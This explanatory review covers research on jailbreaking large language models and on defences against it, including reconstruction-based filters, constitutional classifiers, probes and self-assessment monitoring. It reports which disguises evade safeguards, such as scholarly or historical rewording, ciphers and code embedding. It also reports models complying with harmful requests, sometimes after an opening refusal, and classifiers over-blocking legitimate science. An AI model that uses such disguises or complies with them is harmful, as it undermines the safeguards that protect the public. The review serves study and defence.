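
*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied a much stricter standard to three Anthropic models. It counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, called it harmful. The judges sometimes disagreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the suspected successes, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. In this red-team study, fixed obfuscation almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

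Franco tested all three models with persuasion and with a tree search. Persuasion makes one attempt at each request, while in the tree search an attacking model tries several rewrites and develops the promising ones. Some requests got an empty reply, so the table also gives the rates among requests that got a non-empty one.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
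| Persuasion, answered requests | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, all requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered requests | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came almost entirely from empty replies, some of which its classifiers may have caused. But it did resist persuasion, as hardly any persuasive requests worked even when the model answered. Its successor, Fable 5.1, lost most of that resistance. It gave harmful answers to 45.6% of requests involving psychological manipulation across the two attacks combined.

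Part of the change may be due to the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer model writing the attacks. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on the voting rule. When one judge's vote was enough to count a reply as harmful, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9% for the two attacks combined). When all five judges had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate was about three times as high as Opus 4.8's (4.1% against 1.4%).

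A sample of Fable 5.1's replies showed the opposite of the error Riegler's team had found. About a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with something like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, for instance as a list of manipulative tactics to watch out for. A judge that read only the first few lines would have marked these replies as safe.

These results aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because persuasion gives a model a reason to comply, while the benchmark disguises the request. The fixed obfuscation in Franco's study included methods such as ciphers, role-play and an encyclopedia format, but not rewriting a request as scholarly or bureaucratic prose. Galisai and colleagues tested such rewriting on slightly older models, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15.6% of the rewritten requests under their looser standard. The failure of ciphers against Anthropic's newer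 models therefore doesn't show that those models would also refuse harmful requests written in jargon.

Franco's tests also left out some of the filters and monitoring that chatbots normally have. These safeguards would probably lower the rates further, but they have limits too. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and in less than half a day got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid.

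## Defences that reconstruct what is being asked, 2024 to 2026

Kimi K2.5 answered about three-quarters of the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark's rewritten requests but fewer than 2% of the plain ones. If the rewritten requests could be turned back into plain ones, the model's existing safety training would presumably lead it to refuse most of them. Several defences published since 2024 rely on this idea, trying to recover the plain request behind the text and then judging that request. The paraphrasing defence of 2023 was similar but didn't require the paraphrase to be in plain English.

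Here is a harmless question that could do with reconstruction:

> Regarding a diminutive murine resident of a domestic pantry, what procedure would effect its capture and subsequent relocation without detriment to its continued vitality?

A good reconstruction would be "How do I catch a mouse in my kitchen and release it alive?", while a vague one would be "What is known about mice in houses?" If a harmful request were made this vague, a safeguard would let it through because only a harmless topic would remain. A reconstruction can also add harm that wasn't there. If the model failed to interpret the word "murine", it might return "How do I capture a resident of a house and move them somewhere else?", and the safeguard would block a harmless request because it looked like a kidnapping.

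### Working from the prompt or from the answer

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence in which the model that receives the request also reconstructs it. The model first states the essential intention of the user's message, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then answers the message with that statement in its context, under an instruction to follow its safety policy. Neither step requires training.

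With Intention Analysis, the average attack success rate across eight models and up to five kinds of attack fell from about 51% to 2%. On Vicuna 7B, it fell from 79% to 3%, while the time per request rose from 10 seconds to 17. SmoothLLM took 103 seconds on the same model, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. A version of Intention Analysis that combines its two steps took no extra time on average and worked about as well on Vicuna 13B. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, however, it reduced one attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%, while the two-step version reduced it to 6%.

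When asked, most of the models identified more than 90% of the harmful purposes in one set of disguised requests, but without the defence they gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. Recognising the purpose didn't guarantee a refusal, since MPT-30B identified nearly all the harmful purposes and still gave harmful answers to 19% of the requests.

It's less clear that the reconstruction itself makes the defence work. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the success rate of role-play attacks stayed below 10%. They suggest that the format of the exchange matters in its own right. The instruction to follow the safety policy may also contribute, although an ordinary safety reminder left Vicuna 7B's average at 48%.

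It is also unclear how much the defence hurts harmless users. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek 67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, while some other models' scores hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues consider the overall effect insignificant. Their main tests of helpfulness used ordinary questions, which give little evidence of how often the defence refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

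Intention Analysis still has the model read the attacker's text, which can include a command to ignore safety instructions. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that works from the model's draft answer instead. If the target model drafts an answer rather than refusing, a second model infers the user's request from the draft alone. The target model then receives the inferred request as a new prompt. If it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the original draft.

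This works fairly well against jargon. A draft that recommends a box trap, peanut butter and a distant field makes it clear that the question was about mice, even if the second model doesn't know the word "murine". But if several requests could have led to the draft, the second model is instructed to guess the most harmful one, which makes false positives more likely.

To catch bad guesses, Wang and colleagues check how well the guess predicts the draft. If $S'$ is the guessed request and $O_1,\dots,O_N$ are the first $N$ tokens of the draft, the score is

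$$l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(O_i\mid S',O_1,\dots,O_{i-1}).$$

The system ignores the guess if the score falls below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. A perplexity filter uses the same arithmetic to test whether text looks odd, but here it tests whether a question and an answer belong together.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence. In the "aware" rows, PAIR could try its prompts on the defended system and revise them.

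| Attack and target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5, aware | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 13B | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 13B, aware | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | 92% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

Backtranslation did best in every row, including against Zeng's persuasive prompts, which are the closest of these attacks to scholarly prose. But PAIR's success on Vicuna rose from 6% to 44% once the attack could adapt. Vicuna has weak safety training, and backtranslation can't help if the model would answer the plain request anyway. The PAIR tests used only 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

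The defence increased the time Vicuna took to answer harmless prompts from 42 seconds to 87. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to spot a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds. Vicuna's average quality rating on those prompts fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, and to 6.11 without the check for bad guesses. Wang and colleagues expect the defence to have trouble with ciphers, because the guessing model may be unable to read an encoded answer.

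SENTINEL, a later defence introduced in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing it. It extracts the parts of each that match in meaning and measures how strongly they activate the model's internal refusal signal. If the signal is too strong, SENTINEL stops the answer. Its threshold should let through about 97.5% of harmless prompts, and it cut attack success to around 5% or less. SENTINEL doesn't have to write out a guess at what is being asked, but it requires access to the model's internals.

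### Training the model to reason about the rules

Developers can also train a model to reconstruct requests as part of its ordinary reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training the company's o-series reasoning models to do something like this. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules, whereas ordinary safety training leaves it to infer them from many examples of good behaviour.

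OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model the relevant safety rules along with each prompt, and collects answers in which the model reasons about those rules. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the prompts and answers, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, a second model, given the rules, scores the first model's answers, and the first model learns from the scores. People don't have to write or label any of the examples.

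If refusals fail because safety training covered too few kinds of text, a written rule might generalise better than a collection of examples. OpenAI's published example supports this, though it is only one case. A user sends a request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and asks the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies it as an attempted trick, finds the relevant rule and refuses.

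OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution. Those jailbreaks were already public, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) claims leading results only on "known jailbreaks".

An independent test of later o-series models had more mixed results. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests in eight ways. o3 and o4-mini gave harmful answers to at most 1% of the requests in cipher, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, and to 2% and 3% of those embedded in code, compared with 89%. But when the requests were rewritten as questions about the past, the rates were 61% for o3, 62% for o4-mini and 61% for GPT-4o. Unlike a question about the past, a cipher forces the model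 to work out what the request says and gives it a reason to be suspicious.

Some of those answers may have been harmless history, because the judge saw only the reply and counted any information someone could plausibly misuse. But in a stricter test, another group of researchers wrote 160 malicious programming requests as engineering specifications, and o4-mini produced working malicious code for 53 of them.

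The computation this method adds is hard to separate from the computation that reasoning needs in general. The method needs no second model when a user sends a request, but the model has to reason before it answers, and Zhao's puzzle attack showed that long reasoning can weaken refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, the version before this training.

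### Treating the disguise as evidence

A safeguard may not need to recover a disguised request if it can detect the disguise. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents it) inside the model. In the mouse question, the goal is to catch a mouse and the framing is the mock-scholarly English.

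They had GPT-4.1 write groups of prompts that shared a goal but differed in framing, and others that shared a framing but differed in goal. They then trained a small network to convert a larger model's internal activity into two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The network was trained to give prompts with the same goal similar goal vectors, and prompts with the same framing similar framing vectors. Together, the two vectors also had to preserve enough information to reproduce the original activity.

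Their detector, FrameShield, ignores the goal and looks only at the framing. It learns how framing normally varies from about 1,200 harmless prompts, and gives a new prompt the score

$$s=\lVert z-PP^{\top}z\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the framing vector after rescaling and $PP^{\top}z$ is the part of it that lies along the main directions in which harmless prompts vary. Suppose $z=(1,2,3)$ and harmless prompts vary mainly in the first two numbers. The unexplained part is $(0,0,3)$, so the score is 9. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is higher than those of 95% of harmless prompts, so by design about one harmless prompt in twenty should trigger it.

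The better of two versions classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal activity, classified 59% to 75% correctly. The network took a few hours to train on one GPU and adds little computation per prompt, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

The separation was far from complete. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, since not every framing makes sense with every goal. The larger problem for academics is that a detector built with few examples of harmless scholarly prompts could flag the mouse question for its unusual framing rather than for a harmful goal.

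DoubtProbe (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a failed reconstruction as a warning sign. One model breaks the prompt into labelled pieces, a second writes a new request from those pieces without seeing the original, and a third compares the new request with the original. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if the new request is missing important content or if a separate check finds harmful intent in the original.

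The second model works only from the pieces the first model lists, so it can't restore what was left out or distinguish two requests that produce the same pieces. Suppose the first model lists "resident", "capture" and "relocation" but drops "murine" and the wish to keep the animal alive. The rebuilt request would sound like a kidnapping, and the comparison should reveal that something was missing. DoubtProbe might then block the question because it was hard to summarise, which is a false positive for a different reason.

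On Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3% and blocked 1.9% of harmless requests. The table shows what each check contributed.

| Attack | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and ciphers | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding the request worked very well when it was hidden in code. On PAIR's fluent prose, it worked no better than just asking a model whether the prompt was harmful, presumably because the rebuilt text kept the cover story. Rebuilding could succeed or fail on scholarly prose, depending on whether the first model understood the vocabulary.

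The comparison with other defences may be unreliable. In the same tests, Llama Guard 2 supposedly blocked 71% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions and SmoothLLM blocked 95%, rates that seem too high for either to have been set up well. DoubtProbe's adaptive tests are more informative. In these, three automated attacks that could revise their prompts in response to the defended system succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of requests.

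Yin and colleagues measured only 5% extra delay in a test of ten prompts, because the checks run while the target model is writing its answer. The checks still add more computation than the delay suggests, since each request needs three model calls to rebuild and compare it and a fourth for the direct check.

### Judging both versions

SpecReveal has been tested on something closer to jargon: malicious programming requests written as engineering specifications. Its creators, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, have one model describe in plain language what the specified program would do. A detector then scores the original and the plain description for risk, and the system acts on the higher score:

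$$s^*=\max(s_{\text{original}},s_{\text{plain}}).$$

If the original scores 0.2 and the description 0.9, the system uses 0.9. An accurate description can therefore help the system catch a harmful request that looked harmless, but an inaccurate one can make it flag a harmless request.

They tested it on 100 malicious specifications and 100 harmless programming requests of similar kinds, with o4-mini as the detector.

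| Version judged harmful | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 12 |
| Plain description | 88 | 18 |
| Either | 98 | 21 |
| Both | 80 | 9 |

With translation, the system caught eight more malicious requests but also blocked nine more harmless ones. Translation seems to matter more when the detector is weak. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, judging both versions raised the number of malicious requests caught from 15 to 40 without any false positives. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the system caught all 100 malicious requests but also blocked 49 harmless ones.

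A 21% false-positive rate would be hard to tolerate. If 100 of every 10,000 programming requests were malicious, then at the rates in the table the system would catch 98 of them and block 2,079 harmless ones. The false-positive rate should be lower for ordinary programming requests, because the harmless test requests were chosen to resemble the malicious ones. Many of the false positives involved network administration or programs that keep running in the background, which both administrators and malware authors need.

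In a separate test, SpecReveal blocked 17.3% of harmless specifications and 19.2% of harmless requests in ordinary language, so the specification format itself didn't seem to cause the false positives. A defence against academic jargon would need a similar control, with harmless scholarly questions tested alongside harmful ones. SpecReveal adds one translation and two safety judgements to each request.

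One simpler defence did almost as well. Spotlighting, which marks the prompt as untrusted data, caught 94 of the 100 malicious specifications and blocked 14 harmless requests. WildGuard, a guard model that reads only the original prompt, caught 27 and blocked 25 harmless requests. A capable general model reading the original text may therefore provide most of the benefit of reconstruction, at least for specifications it can understand.

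### When the plain request is ambiguous

Even a perfect reconstruction may not show whether a request is harmful. To address this problem, Xu and colleagues tested a simple filter. They asked each of 11 models to rate how likely a prompt was to be harmless, from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and blocked any prompt rated below 2. A separate copy of the same model then answered the remaining prompts. The table gives averages for the eight kinds of rewriting.

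| Kind of rewriting | Harmful answers, no filter | Passed the filter | Harmful answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed special mode | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Reversed text | 48.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Code | 61.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Nested fiction | 52.4% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Cipher | 49.4% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Novel writing | 54.1% | 49.6% | 34.6% |
| Security training | 16.1% | 52.6% | 9.5% |
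| Questions about the past | 56.6% | 75.1% | 42.8% |

The filter stopped nearly all the requests that looked strange, even though the same models often answered them without it. It stopped far fewer of the requests that looked ordinary. The models' explanations suggest why. They rejected a code-based request as an obvious attempt to get past safety filters, but accepted a question about extortion in history as academic. Prompts that the models rated as more like normal requests generally passed more often, though this is a correlation across only eight methods.

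Xu and colleagues then wrote requests designed to look ordinary, and two versions passed the filter 96% and 87% of the time on average. With o4-mini as the filter, telling it what to look for cut the pass rates from 65% to 15% for one version and from 53% to 8% for the other. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests the stricter filter blocked, or whether an attacker could adapt to it. Their results therefore don't show that there must be a trade-off between stopping these requests and serving ordinary users.

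The more basic difficulty is that two people can send the same words for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a common scam works, and ten of them want to run it. A filter given only the question has to treat them all alike, either answering and perhaps helping the ten, or refusing and failing the other 990. Better reconstruction can't change this, because the request is already plain.

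People also disagree about what a chatbot should do in such cases. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests. When someone wanted a list of common scams to check whether their parents had fallen for one, 54% leaned towards answering and 14% towards refusing. When someone wanted to know how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23% leaned towards answering, 35% towards refusing, and the rest were unsure. When someone wanted to know how a person had made a bomb in a high school chemistry lab, two-thirds leaned towards refusing.

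Xu and colleagues mention two possibilities that they did not test. A chatbot could give a response between a full answer and a refusal, such as explaining how to recognise a scam without writing one. Earlier messages might also give some clue to what the user wants.

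## Classifiers around deployed models and their cost, 2025 to 2026

SpecReveal blocked about a fifth of the harmless programming requests in its test, far too many for a chatbot with millions of users who mostly make harmless requests. Since January 2025, Anthropic has released the most detailed public figures on classifiers that guard real chatbots, including their block rates, false alarms and computing requirements.

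### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what a chatbot may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons allow it to explain high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not to help anyone buy or purify restricted chemicals.

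A model without safety training wrote both harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers then had models translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques, keeping the meaning the same. They rewrote the harmless examples too, so that the classifiers wouldn't just learn to treat odd wording as a sign of harm. Training on many forms of each request directly addresses mismatched generalisation. Classifiers were generally more accurate when they were larger and trained on more data and more kinds of rewriting. The effect of size fits Wei's argument that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards.

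One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it is written. After each token $t$, the second classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a constitution banned instructions for boiling eggs and the threshold was 0.9. The estimate might be 0.05 after a few lines on the history of breakfast, 0.4 after a mention of a pan of simmering water, and 0.95 when the answer reached a cooking time. The user would see the text about breakfast and the pan, but not the cooking time.

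### What the first red teamers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version (red teaming) to see whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants knew how the system was built. After a first submission, most could learn which answers had passed and try once more. An answer passed if it covered at least half as much of a checklist as answers from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours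 on the attempts, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

However, the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that strict can withstand many attacks, but few people would want to use a chatbot that has one.

The best reports mostly reworded questions to look innocuous or drew out very long answers. A long answer can score points on a checklist simply by including more material, and Sharma and colleagues thought that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. They also reran a sample of the red teamers' prompts on other versions of the system. Only about 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training, probably because rewording the questions had changed their meaning. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered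 it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

As the 16% figure suggests, a person who rewords a request in innocuous terms to get past a filter may lose some of its meaning.

For everyday use, the researchers trained smaller classifiers on a longer list of permitted topics. These classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False positives rose more noticeably for chemistry. The classifiers covered only chemical weapons, and the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when the rules covered all four kinds of weapon.

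The red teamers in the paper never attacked this lower-compute version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bounty programme, presumably not the one in the paper, in which someone found one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 system had one classifier for questions and another for answers. Further testing showed that the answer classifier could miss harmful answers whose meaning depended on the question. For example, "Leave it in for seven minutes, or nine if you want it firmer" could be about an egg, a custard or a hair treatment, and only the question shows which.

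Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the question. They again paid people to attack the system, this time with eight questions, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, less than half the rate. But these counts are small enough that the difference could be chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

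Reading both sides with a larger classifier cost 50% more, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one, and because it never refuses anything itself, it can afford to be jumpy. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs about a third of a unit, and 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage, the average cost is

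$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.43.$$

The lighter classifier accounts for most of the remaining computation. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity the chatbot already produces while writing its answer, which adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one alarming word couldn't trigger it, which should help people who use such words often in their work.

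If the probe is suspicious, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks anything above 0. A chemistry student's question scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, so the student gets an answer. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

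| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of what running the model takes. The improvement in false positives is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which used a different set of rules and a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about 30%, and the two intermediate systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

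The final system's low vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its answers, but other work on internal detectors is less encouraging. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) rebuilt a detector called Latent Guard on 15 models. It scored about 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nearly all the harmful examples in its training were requests the model had refused, so it couldn't learn to distinguish harm from refusal. Such a detector would be least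 useful when a jailbreak works, because the model then doesn't refuse. Anthropic's probe may avoid this problem because it was trained on a classifier's verdicts about whole exchanges.

### OpenAI, Google and government testers

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A request full of jargon should have trouble evading the first stage, since one written like a microbiology paper is even more obviously about biology than a plain one. But the first stage also passes on microbiologists' routine questions, which the second still has to distinguish from dangerous ones.

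Google DeepMind published a design much like Anthropic's in the same month. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent papers, calls the two "strikingly similar" and says the teams worked independently. This makes it more likely that probes are a good idea for models in general, not just Claude.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes the system's design, its known weaknesses, the detailed content policy and the classifiers' scores during testing. This is close to the standard that Nasr and colleagues recommend, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The vulnerability rates in the table come from a bounty programme, which is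 a much easier test.

Government experts also contributed to a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, in a test on synthetic conversations, the classifier correctly labelled all of the harmless ones and almost 95% of the harmful ones. Real conversations may well be messier.

The number of hours people spend on attacks is becoming a less useful measure of security. In 2026, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people in its own bounty programmes on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A defence that withstands 1,700 hours of human attacks might therefore fail within two days against an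 automated system. Developers can also use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. The same fault turned off logging, which must make it harder to find out whether anyone misused the model.

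### Fable 5 and the safety margin

When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers it, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged loses less than if it were refused. Anthropic relied on this when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the classifiers would block some benign requests at first.

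Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the policy as a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets something harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its computer-security safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

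The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic had already seen and trained against. Like spam filters' strong results against padding they had been retrained on, it gives little assurance about new disguises. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say how much more often.

Whether the new classifier was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities without any special access. By that account, the classifier mostly stops Fable 5 from giving help that people can get elsewhere, and it interrupts ordinary programmers more often. The government presumably considered the technique more dangerous when it imposed the restrictions.

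Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. An attack success rate measures at most part of this. For example, a jailbreak that rewrote requests in scholarly language and worked on 90% of them would still score low on the first criterion if it produced only textbook material.

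### Why scientists get the false alarms

A classifier for biological weapons has to look for vocabulary, methods and organisms that also appear in biologists' everyday work. Some legitimate research also involves the dangerous material itself. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

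Disguising harmful requests as academic writing gets some of them through, and when developers respond by treating technical prose with more suspicion, nearly everyone affected is a real scientist, student or doctor. The general public rarely asks about protein purification, so the false-positive rate across all traffic can be tiny even if the rate for chemists is high. Sharma's team found a higher false-positive rate on chemistry questions, and Cunningham's team found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

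*Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how large the effect could be with Fable 5. The model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second among the models tested. When the testers counted blocked answers as failures, it fell to 55.56% and 94th place. The classifiers must have blocked roughly two-fifths of the questions. The tests probably took place before the change in August, because the weaker model that took over was Opus 4.8.

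For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the biology classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through much more often, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes a user who complained that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

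The resulting 85% fall in biology blocks benefits users but doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. If the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one blocks 150, those 150 might include all ten harmful ones or none. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use material, but didn't publish how often it does.

More harmless science in the training data should help, but a classifier also needs ordinary harmless text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard model whose only harmless training examples were safe requests containing alarming words. The model gave 7% to 11% of everyday chatbot prompts a risk score close to the maximum. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid flagging those prompts reduced the share of harmful requests it caught to 40%. Adding ordinary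 prompts to the training data fixed the problem.

When a virologist and a would-be attacker send the same words, better training can't separate them. The developer needs other information about the users. Anthropic has started to use such information in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive safeguards on some Claude models. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists access control and monitoring as the two main safeguards that developers apply at deployment. Verification helps people who have an employer or university to vouch for them, but it would probably do less for a curious teenager or a retired chemist.

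### Asking the model that gave the answer

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that general-purpose models, when simply asked whether a question was "harmful or not", were much better at identifying harmful questions than specialised commercial safeguards. Yet the same models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large.

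Anthropic's self-assessment uses this gap. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor the report.

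This check takes little extra computation because the model has just read the conversation and the computer still holds the results in memory. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the beginning. The extra computation is less than 2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

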